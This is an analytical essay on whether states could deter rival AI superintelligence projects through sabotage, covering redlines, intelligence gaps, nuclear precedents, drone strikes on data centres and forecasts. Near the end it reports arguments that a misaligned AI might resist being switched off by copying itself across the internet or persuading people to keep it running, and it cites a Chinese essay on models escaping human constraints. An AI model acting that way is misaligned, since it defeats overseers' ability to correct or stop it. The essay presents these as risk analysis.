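Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest parts of an AI project to count. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers that they don't reliably show how close a country is to superintelligence, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter just as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies spent on their leading models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. A commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute compares the shock to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and notes that Washington found it much easier to detect a secret Soviet test explosion.

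DeepSeek is a weaker example than it looks, because the company had published a detailed paper on the model underlying R1 a month earlier. The officials had missed a public warning. A laboratory that kept its automated researchers to itself would not publish such a paper.

Poor information can lead a state to act against a harmless project or to miss a dangerous one. In Arnold's examples, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud service, or it might overlook a powerful new model design and never act. Efforts to avoid one mistake tend to cause more of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 projects an intelligence agency watches are real attempts at full automation. The agency flags 90% of the real attempts and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless projects. It then has 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones,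 so nearly three in four are false. If it waits for confirmation from a second, independent source that is equally accurate, it flags about 16 real attempts and only two or three harmless projects. But it now misses almost a fifth of the real attempts, and it has lost time waiting.

Arnold thinks China would find it easier to track American progress than the United States would to track China's, even though he counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites. His reason is that Western laboratories have lax security, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces fewer limits in catching spies. Chinese companies often release their models openly, which gives American analysts some help, but only with finished models.

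Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful about observation. They expect satellites to find large data centres easily and spies to learn much of what goes on inside. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies need little reason to watch a rival's AI projects, since they do this sort of work even when the stakes are low. Inspections could later fill some gaps. One precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. An AI inspector might similarly read the code inside a data centre and report only whether the owner was complying.

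This case is convincing for buildings but much less so for what happens in them. A satellite can show that a site uses as much electricity as a town, but not whether its chips are serving customers or running thousands of automated researchers. To learn that, a state needs access to the laboratory, and even then the answer may be unclear. METR's staff disagreed on some points after seeing Anthropic's internal data. But a spy doesn't have to measure the speed of research as carefully as METR tried to. A foreign government might learn most of what it wants to know from a few private messages in which researchers complain that they no longer choose the experiments.

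Spying is also dangerous because a laboratory that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the intruder came to monitor its work or steal it. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced, which would be a sensible way to avoid sabotage. A government that knows its rival does this has much less reason to trust evidence that the rival is far from the threshold.

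### Fully autonomous research as a redline

Intelligence gathering is of limited use to a government that doesn't know what to look for. According to CNAS, the emergence of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would mean too little to serve as a redline. They instead propose fully autonomous AI research, or intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its owner runs 10,000 copies day and night, and the copies design the next generation without people.

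This redline doesn't affect most of a country's AI industry. An operation large enough to cross it would need many chips, which spies could look for.

Laboratories are approaching the threshold gradually, which makes it harder for a rival to stop them. David Abecassis of MIRI calls this "salami slicing", a term from older debates about deterrence for advancing in steps too small to justify a response. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led grew steeply during 2026, but no single month would have given Beijing an obvious reason to act. The end of the process may be just as hard to recognise. A company could formally stay within the permitted limit by keeping one engineer to approve every decision, even though the research would be nearly as fast without that engineer.

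Nobody has settled where the danger begins, even within one country. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that the United States prepare to steer companies away from the riskiest research once automation passes certain thresholds, but it says those thresholds still have to be specified. American regulators could at least demand a company's records, while a foreign government would have to apply a similar standard from outside.

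Abecassis sees several problems with drawing the line earlier, at the abilities a model would need before it could do research alone. A model trained to be a better programmer will probably be a better AI researcher too, so the line would cover much ordinary progress. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and further training and better tools can add abilities after testing. He would prefer a line at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in large data centres, both of which outsiders can see. That would leave a wide margin for error, but it would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also come late, because companies have already built very large data centres, and a rival would have to demand that they stop using them for AI development or open them to monitoring.

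Abecassis also finds circular reasoning in the original proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't detect, and it may not be able to detect one until the inspectors arrive. A state could get around this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI research until its rival let inspectors in. Abecassis calls this blackmail and thinks states would have reason to resist it.

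### Can a vague redline work?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise redlines. They point to vague American threats against cyberattackers and to laws, which often rely on words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Rivals could begin with a loose understanding and refine it by talking about particular projects.

A vague redline can have advantages over an exact one. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that an exact redline lets an opponent safely come right up to it, while a vaguer threat might keep the opponent well away. Leaders also dislike commitments that leave them no room for manoeuvre. According to Mueller, American and Russian leaders have often declined to carry out such threats in the past decade.

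But the comparisons are less helpful than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. The American threat is vague about how bad a cyberattack would have to be, but everyone would notice a power cut across half the country. With automated research, governments would be unsure both where the limit was and whether it had been crossed. "Reasonable" works in law because courts have applied the word to thousands of cases, and people can look up the results. No court would define a recursion for the two governments, so one might first learn what the other counts as a recursion by being attacked.

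### How much time would there be?

Abecassis's other objection is that some people find it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. He adds that, in any case, responding once AI researchers are already at work is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Hendrycks and Khoja take the objection to assume a recursion lasting days to weeks. They reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. They add that if this proved wrong, inspections could support an earlier redline with a wider margin.

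They are probably right about the length of the process, given the minimum generation time that Ord expects. But months may not be enough time for a rival to respond. Suppose a rival needs two months to confirm a suspicion, two to issue a warning and wait for an answer, and two to act and find out whether the action worked. The table applies this six-month requirement to the earlier example, in which six generations of models lead to superintelligence and the first takes a year to build.

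| How long each generation takes | Total time | Latest point to become suspicious | Generations finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 72 months | Month 66 | 5 |
| Half as long as the last, but never under 3 months | 30 months | Month 24 | 4 |
| Half as long as the last, but never under 1 month | 24.5 months | Month 18.5 | 2 |
| Half as long as the last, with no minimum | 23.6 months | Month 17.6 | 1 |

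In the last case the whole process takes nearly two years, well within the range Hendrycks and Khoja describe. But the rival has to become suspicious before the laboratory finishes its second generation, when the acceleration has barely begun and could easily come from an ordinary research team having a good year.

MAIM's escalation ladder worsens the shortage of time, because each pause for the other side to reconsider adds to the six months. A government that feared running out of time could skip the mild steps, but then its first message would be a severe attack.

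In the gradual transition that Mazarr expects, a government would have years to respond but would find it even harder to say what it was responding to.

### How much would an attacker have to disable?

Mazarr objects that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets. That objection would matter less if losing a few sites crippled research, but Parrack's square-root rule for computing power suggests that it might not.

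| Share of research chips disabled | Research speed that remains |
|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99% | 10% |

A government could also replace lost chips by taking them from other uses. If a laboratory did its research on a tenth of the country's AI chips and lost them all, the other nine-tenths could in principle replace them. Wildeford and Delaney expect a developer to move its training to other facilities in this way and rebuild what it lost.

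The square-root rule probably understates the damage from a well-chosen attack, though. It accounts only for the number of working chips, and after an attack the remaining ones may be scattered across the country and busy with other work. Training a large model is much easier with many chips close together, and few sites have enough of them. A state also couldn't quickly move these sites out of reach. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

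Instead of attacking data centres, a rival could block the fragile chip supply chains that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. This partly answers Mazarr, since a few companies are much easier to put pressure on than hundreds of sites. But a blockade stops only new chips. If a laboratory's stock would normally double in a year, a six-month blockade leaves it with 29% fewer chips than it would have had, and by the square-root rule its research is only about 16% slower. A blockade could therefore help over several years, but it would do almost nothing against a recursion already under way.

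The option is also easier for the United States than for China. The United States already limits China's chip supply in peacetime through export controls. China would find it hard to cut off American companies without interfering with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and that could start the war that sabotage was supposed to avoid.

Covert interference with software is less risky but probably also less effective. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. In the tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace, and he had yet to see even missile strikes halt development. He admits that the sample is limited. The designers of an exercise also decide in advance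 how much damage an attack can do.

A low chance of success may not deter an attacker. Mueller points out that strong defences deter an attack only if the attacker has something to lose by trying, and that some ways of attacking AI projects put little at stake. Projects also have so many weak points that protecting some may achieve little, because the attacker can choose another. States may therefore be more likely to harass each other's laboratories repeatedly than to attempt a single decisive attack.

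### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Past attempts to stop a rival's technology by force give some idea of how much time an attacker can expect to gain. The simplest target was the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Israeli aircraft wrecked in a single attack in June 1981, before it had started operating. Iraq never replaced it. Scholars disagree about how much delay the raid caused, partly because they disagree about whether Iraq could have made bomb material there while inspectors and French technicians were watching. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret effort to enrich uranium, which lasted until the 1991 Gulf War.

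An AI project confined to one building would be about as exposed as Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. But today's laboratories can move a model to another site, so the raid is a poorer guide to what an attacker could achieve than Iraq's reaction, which was to hide and disperse its nuclear programme. A state that lost a data centre to an air raid would have strong reason to do the same with its next AI project, and the attacker would get less warning the second time.

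Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Hendrycks and colleagues mention it as a model for covert sabotage. Abecassis counters that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's program run from a few months to about two years, and Iran soon replaced the broken machines. Sabotage of an AI project might stay hidden for longer, because developers can't fully predict how a training run will turn out and may blame a bad result on chance. But the damage might be easier to repair, because a laboratory that discovers corrupted software can restore a clean copy, while Iran had to build new centrifuges.

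In June 2025 Israel and then the United States openly bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and Israel killed a number of nuclear scientists. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and attacked the nuclear programme as part of a much wider campaign. Nobody can now measure how long the 2025 damage alone would have lasted, and nobody can yet say with confidence how much delay the second campaign added.

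The missing uranium is the closest parallel to AI in this history. Even after heavy bombing of known sites, the attackers couldn't be sure they had dealt with the most valuable material. A model's weights would be much easier to hide than several hundred kilograms of uranium, and the owner could keep copies in several places. The attackers also benefited from years of international inspections, which had given outsiders a detailed picture of Iran's declared sites. A government that has seen this may be slower to let inspectors into its data centres.

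### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran's retaliation in March 2026 provided the first real evidence about attacks on data centres. Amazon said that Iranian drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, judged this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

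Amazon divides its Emirati operation into three zones, a common way to keep services running if one fails. Iran's attack disabled two of them on the same day. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages in banking and payment services. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Iran had by then hit sites in the UAE and Bahrain several times, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* attributes the long disruption to these repeated strikes.

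These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are easy to damage, and they suggest that spare capacity meant for accidents may not survive a deliberate attack. They are much weaker evidence that an attack could stop AI research. The sites provided general cloud services and were close to Iran, in countries without nuclear weapons, and the attacks had no reported effect on the leading American laboratories. Customers who had copies of their software in another region could restart there.

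A laboratory could do the same with its models if it still had enough chips elsewhere. The chips are harder to replace than Iran's centrifuges, which Iran could make itself. An attack on a few very large data centres, followed by a blockade of new chips, could therefore cause a longer delay than either measure alone. This is the most plausible way to stop a project for more than a few months, but it would be an unmistakable act of war.

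A shorter delay might still change the order of the race. Bessent estimated the American lead at three to six months, and Amazon expected its repairs to take about that long. If an attack delayed the leader by six months, a rival that had been three months behind would be three months ahead. The former leader would still have its models on back-up disks, and it would now have the same reason to attack that its rival had before.

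## Would leaders believe the threat and choose to attack?

Leaders will be tempted by an attack that changes the order of the race only if they think the race matters enough to justify it. The declining state in the worked example knew every number, but real leaders have to act on guesses. The table shows how likely the declining state must think its rival's breakthrough is before it prefers war, with the stakes and the odds of winning unchanged.

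| Cost of war to each side | The declining state attacks if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 or more | It never attacks |

Two governments with the same intelligence could therefore make opposite decisions if one expects a short exchange of cyberattacks and the other expects a general war. Nobody outside the inner circles of Xi Jinping or an American president knows what figures either leader would put in this table. Researchers have to infer them from war games, earlier leaders' decisions in similar positions, and public statements.

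### What war games can show

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on 43 games that they and other facilitators ran over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

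According to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, RAND has run hundreds of simulations for officials, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Each of its "Day After AGI" exercises opens with an acute crisis for the United States that also signals the approach of transformative AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor then leads the group towards a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the exercise about a Chinese crash programme. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of another exercise, in which players formed a mock Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security.

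The results of games can't be turned into odds of a real attack, even when they are alarming. Katzke and Futerman cite one game in which direct military conflict was a regular outcome for states that fell behind, and players in the exercises Abecassis describes kept sabotaging each other. But players don't have to live with the consequences of ordering a missile strike. The designers also decide how large the AI breakthrough is and how certain everyone can be about it, when what leaders would believe about both is in dispute. And when Westerners play the Chinese team, their choices reflect what Westerners expect of China.

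Rich Girven of RAND says the Day After exercises aim for preparedness rather than prediction, and values them for showing how people reason and hesitate under deep uncertainty. The exercises are well suited to this, because a game can reveal that nobody in the room knows who should assess a rival's claims, or that players treat an accident as an attack. Organisers could learn more about beliefs by running one crisis many times, telling half the groups that the breakthrough would be decisive and the other half that it would not. Four runs of a scenario are too few for that comparison, since a single forceful player can change a group's decision.

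### Why the United States did not attack China in 1964

Leaders have twice considered attacking a major power's nuclear programme and held back. The better documented case is American planning against China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that this went well beyond speculation. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s, and another official said he mused about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. His officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks, and after talks with a Nationalist Chinese general in 1963 they considered a commando raid from Taiwan. They also asked Moscow to join them, but Khrushchev refused.

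China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964 without interference, partly because of a study by Robert Johnson, a State Department official. Johnson concluded in late 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), he argued that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would leave the United States with its basic military advantage, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably.

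The Diplomat's title gives President Lyndon Johnson too much credit. Burr and Richelson show that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was still attracted to using force after the study appeared. But by late summer 1964 Johnson had an election to fight and wanted to avoid a confrontation, and the Soviets still would not help. Bundy's memorandum of 15 September, published by the National Security Archive, shows that the administration had provisionally ruled out a strike. It then looked for ways to slow China's progress through trade controls, much as the United States now does with chips.

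In the terms of the worked example, Robert Johnson argued that the shift in power would be too small to justify even a war with few losses. His analysis came late. American intelligence had been estimating since 1960 when China might test a bomb, but in Kennedy's first two years nobody in the government comprehensively analyzed what a nuclear China would mean.

American officials also knew less about their target than they thought. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and were startled when the test used enriched uranium. An attack aimed only at plutonium production would have missed the material China used. A government planning to sabotage a rival's AI project could make a similar mistake if it assumed that the breakthrough would come from the largest training run.

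### What the Soviet threat achieved in 1969

The second case followed border fighting between the Soviet Union and China in March 1969. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2001) show that Moscow worried about China's nuclear potential, and that some American officials thought the Soviet Union might attack Chinese nuclear sites. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such an attack.

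Hearing of these soundings convinced Chinese leaders that Moscow was serious, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). China put its small nuclear force on full alert for the only time in its history, and by October its leaders had left Beijing. Border talks began that month, although a settlement took more than a decade.

The reasons for Soviet restraint are less certain. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, later wrote that the defence minister favoured a massive nuclear attack, while others feared an endless war with a country of China's size. He added that the Soviet embassy in Washington helped settle the argument by warning in a report that the United States would not stay passive. Shevchenko did not witness all of this, and defectors have reasons to embellish, but it would not be surprising if Soviet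 leaders feared an endless war or an American response.

MAIM's supporters can take a little encouragement from this episode, because a threat to destroy a strategic programme led a rival to negotiate without an attack. It also shows the danger of such threats, because China expected a surprise nuclear attack that autumn and a false alarm could have been disastrous. The talks, however, were about the border, and China kept its nuclear weapons.

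The two cases suggest that leaders find it hard to order an attack on a large country, even one with few or no nuclear weapons. The states that were attacked, Iraq and Iran, could not strike back with nuclear weapons. China and the United States can now do each other far more harm than China could have done to anyone in 1964 or 1969, which makes restraint even more likely.

But in both cases the state that held back was much stronger than China and expected to stay stronger. Kennedy did not think a Chinese bomb would put the United States at Mao's mercy. Leaders who believed superintelligence would give a rival a decisive strategic advantage would expect to be at that rival's mercy, and no past decision shows how they would behave.

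### What American officials say

American officials often talk about winning in AI. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a strategy in January 2026 to speed up the military's use of AI, he promised to "ensure we lead in military AI", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The plan would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models. Officials told CNN that the country could not risk being behind in AI if it one day had to face China.

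This is the language of ordinary military competition, and it fits Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. "This decision is nuts," said Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the decision by arguing that progress had plateaued and that the critics' fears depend on superintelligence being close. The events of 2026 have made the claim about a plateau out of date. The critics' fears do still depend on superintelligence being close, which suggests that policy could change quickly if the president changed his mind about the timetable.

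That view may be changing. On 20 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

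A September summit in Washington had produced less. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, accuses both governments and the AI industry of choosing ceremony over action there. Two months later, the leaders at least had a phrase to build on. Judging by his remarks, the president doesn't seem about to bomb a data centre, though he doesn't seem to have settled on a view either.

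### What Chinese leaders seem to fear

The most striking Chinese statement appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

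Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. He is probably right that it matters, because party journals choose such words with care and lower-ranking officials can now repeat them safely. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence.

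The warning takes up one sentence, and the rest of the essay also tempers it. The author spends much more space on deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and export controls that damage trust. He or she does not call for a slowdown. The author asks governments to set safety red lines and keep AI under human control, but suggests that cooperation start with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The author also opposes putting one country's security above another's. A leadership that followed this advice would worry about losing control of AI but would still be far from signing a treaty or making a threat.

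In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. An official who thinks mainly about domestic order has less reason to watch for an American breakthrough.

China's response to Amodei's proposal shows how hard it is to infer leaders' beliefs from official reactions. The Foreign Ministry called his September essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Some observers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) found scepticism rather than rejection, much of it about Amodei's motives or whether the plan could work. Some influential Chinese policy experts privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried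 about the risks of frontier AI and interested in slowing down.

The timing supports their reading. In June and July, Sam Altman, several Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require slower development, and Beijing made no official reply. It reacted only when Amodei combined the idea with tighter export controls and described the Communist Party as the main danger. Sheehan and Zhuang write that the Party will always respond to the attack rather than the proposal. Still, private conversations with policy experts reveal little about what Xi thinks, and his opinion matters more than all of theirs.

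Delaney gave a 70% probability that Chinese leaders expect to lose nearly all their power if the United States builds superintelligence first. None of these sources shows that they expect this. They might believe it privately, and if they did, they would have good reason to keep quiet. But on the public record, 70% looks too high for now.

### Would China rather follow than disrupt?

A government that is behind can also copy the leader, which would suit China because it seems more interested in applying AI than in building superintelligence. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese political economist, expects the American "AI bubble" to burst, according to the introduction to an English translation of his essay, *China's AI Strategy*. Someone who believes that has no reason to attack American data centres, because he expects investors to stop funding them.

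A state that follows also avoids paying for ideas that fail, and can learn from the leader's papers and products. An attack would put at risk its access to these and to foreign chips and markets. A Chinese leader who trusts his engineers to stay only a few months behind could reasonably expect the shift in power to be too small to fight over, and would still get most of AI's economic benefits.

China's strategy of following American laboratories works only while they release something to follow, and a laboratory could decide to keep its automated researchers to itself. Beijing could then come to prefer disruption within a few months, with no warning in its earlier behaviour. American officials who took comfort from China's patience would be relying on their own companies to keep releasing their systems.

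Chinese companies may be changing the leadership's view. The blogger jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that these companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so, they expect a strong product rather than a decisive weapon, and will probably describe it that way to officials.

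### A false alarm at sea

Leaders can also attack because of a false belief. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to its sources, armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when the military discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

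It would be an exaggeration to say that the two countries were minutes from war. The account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Someone caught the mistake, and boarding a freighter is far less serious than attacking a laboratory.

The mistake is still worrying because it concerned something easy to check. Analysts have spent eighty years learning what nuclear components look like, and a boarding party could have opened the containers. Evidence that a laboratory has automated its research would be far more ambiguous. An agreement to keep people in military decisions, such as the one Bessent described, would not have helped, because people were already making the decisions and the error was in the report they trusted.

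Waiting for a second source is a standard protection against false alarms, but AI weakens it. In the earlier example, an intelligence agency mistakenly flagged 49 harmless AI projects, and a second, independent source cut these to two or three. If the second source were instead an agency whose analysts used the same chatbot as the first, and it repeated half of the first agency's errors, about 25 false alarms would remain. They would also look more convincing because two agencies agreed. Officials told CNN that parts of the American government use different tools under different safety standards. This may make their mistakes less alike.

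### The trouble with telling leaders more

Officials need to know about AI in order to prepare for it, but the same knowledge can also tempt them to attack, which is Clark's dilemma. Warnings about misalignment pose the same problem. An official who learns that superintelligence might escape control has a reason to slow their own country's project, and also a reason to stop everyone else's.

The worked example can show how each belief changes the decision. Suppose war lowers each side's payoff by 1.5, which makes attacking worth 1.5 to the declining state. Suppose also that a war would wreck the rival's project whoever won, and that the declining state loses 2 if the rival loses control of its AI.

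| What the declining state's leaders believe | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance that the rival makes the breakthrough | 1.6 | Wait |
| 60% chance | 1.4 | Attack |
| 40% chance, and then a one-in-four chance that the rival loses control | 1.4 | Attack |
| 20% chance, because the rival has slowed down, and the same one-in-four chance | 1.7 | Wait |

In the third row, the leaders change their minds after hearing that the technology is dangerous, even though they have learned nothing new about the rival's progress. The fourth row shows what happens if the rival's leaders hear the same warning and act on it. Warnings about misalignment are therefore safest when both governments receive them, believe them and can see each other respond, and they may do harm if they reach only the government that is behind.

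Leaders read the news, and sooner or later someone will brief them on the threat, perhaps an official who wants an attack, so keeping them ignorant won't work. But advisers can control what else goes into the briefing. Leaders who hear that a rival may soon automate its research should hear in the same meeting how uncertain that is, how little time an attack might gain, and what the rival could do in return. If they came to put the loss from war at 2 instead of 1.5, waiting would be the better choice in every row of the table.

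For almost his entire presidency, Kennedy had estimates of when China might test a nuclear bomb. His officials were drawing up plans to attack before anyone had worked out how much a Chinese bomb would change.

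## How the risk of conflict compares with the risk of misaligned AI

Governments have to judge whether preventive war or misaligned AI is the greater danger, because the answer affects how they should respond to rivals' AI projects. A government that mainly fears war should avoid alarming its rivals, even if that means tolerating their projects, while one that mainly fears misalignment might accept some extra risk of war to slow those projects down.

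### What forecasters expect

Few people have estimated the probability of war over AI research in particular. Burdette and Demelash consider it unlikely in absolute terms, and most published figures cover nuclear or great-power war from any cause. Open Nuclear Network (2024), a Vienna organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk, published a survey of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires, but there is no record of past nuclear wars to check the estimates against. Harvard's Belfer Center presents this kind of forecasting as a complement to formal models and war games, which also have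 limits.

Forecasts of great-power war are higher. Four forecasters from Samotsvety (2024), a group that specialises in such estimates, put the chance of a third world war at 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%, for a combined estimate of 15%. One commenter cited forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which at the time were 10% for a war between the United States and China by 2035 and 20% for a third world war by 2050. Another commenter put the chance of a war between the two countries within ten years above 50%.

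Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert puts it at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% by 2030 if progress is rapid.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) comes closest to putting the two risks on a common scale, because its participants answered similar questions about nuclear weapons and AI.

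| Event | Forecasters | Median or site estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | Experts, 2024 | 5% |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Nuclear experts, 2022 | 8% |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
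| The same | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe on that scale by 2030, if progress is rapid | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | 1% |
| War between the United States and China by 2035 | Metaculus, 2024 | 10% |

The tournament's superforecasters offer the fairest comparison because they estimated both risks. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The experts rated AI the likelier cause, but nuclear specialists estimated the nuclear risk and AI specialists estimated the AI risk, and people often enter a field because its dangers worry them. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, participants disagreed less about nuclear risks than about AI. The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, so its AI forecasts predate nearly all the evidence on automated research.

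### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

A disaster that kills 10% of humanity would kill about 820 million people, more than eighty times the threshold in the 2024 nuclear survey. The forecasts also cover different periods. If the nuclear experts' 5% were spread evenly over the years to 2045, about 1.5 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. That is slightly more than the 1% that experts gave for an AI catastrophe under rapid progress, but the AI forecast uses a much higher death threshold.

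The categories also overlap. A nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system could count under both. Forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI-assisted military systems were among the more likely sources of some of the AI disasters it asked about. The 5% also includes wars that have nothing to do with AI, such as a nuclear war over Kashmir. Neither kind of forecast isolates the risk of war caused by a race in AI research or the risk of disaster caused by a misaligned system.

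Surveys of AI researchers come closer to measuring the risk of misalignment. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2023, 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is not an estimate of catastrophe, because a system can seek power and fail to get it. Counting deaths can also miss the harm, because a system that took control of the world's institutions might kill few people at first.

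The figures can't show which danger is more likely, but they give some reason to reject the extreme views that one danger is negligible or that the other is nearly certain.

### Which would be worse, and which could people undo?

The tournament's forecasters also estimated the risk of human extinction, defined to include a fall to fewer than 5,000 survivors. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates gives a rough idea of how likely they thought each kind of catastrophe was to lead to extinction.

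| Forecasters | Chance of extinction by 2100 | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, on nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 7% |
| AI experts, on AI | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, on nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, on AI | 0.38% | 18% |

On these figures, a nuclear catastrophe is between a tenth and just over a quarter as likely as an AI catastrophe to end in extinction. This comparison is crude because it divides one median by another, and the two medians may come from different people's answers. But the gap is large in both groups.

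This is probably because a war has survivors who can rebuild, and the people fighting it have some motive to stop. A misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody in a position to correct it. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that people could just switch it off, because being switched off would defeat almost any goal the system had. To prevent that, it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They think the only chance to stop such a system would come before it became superintelligent.

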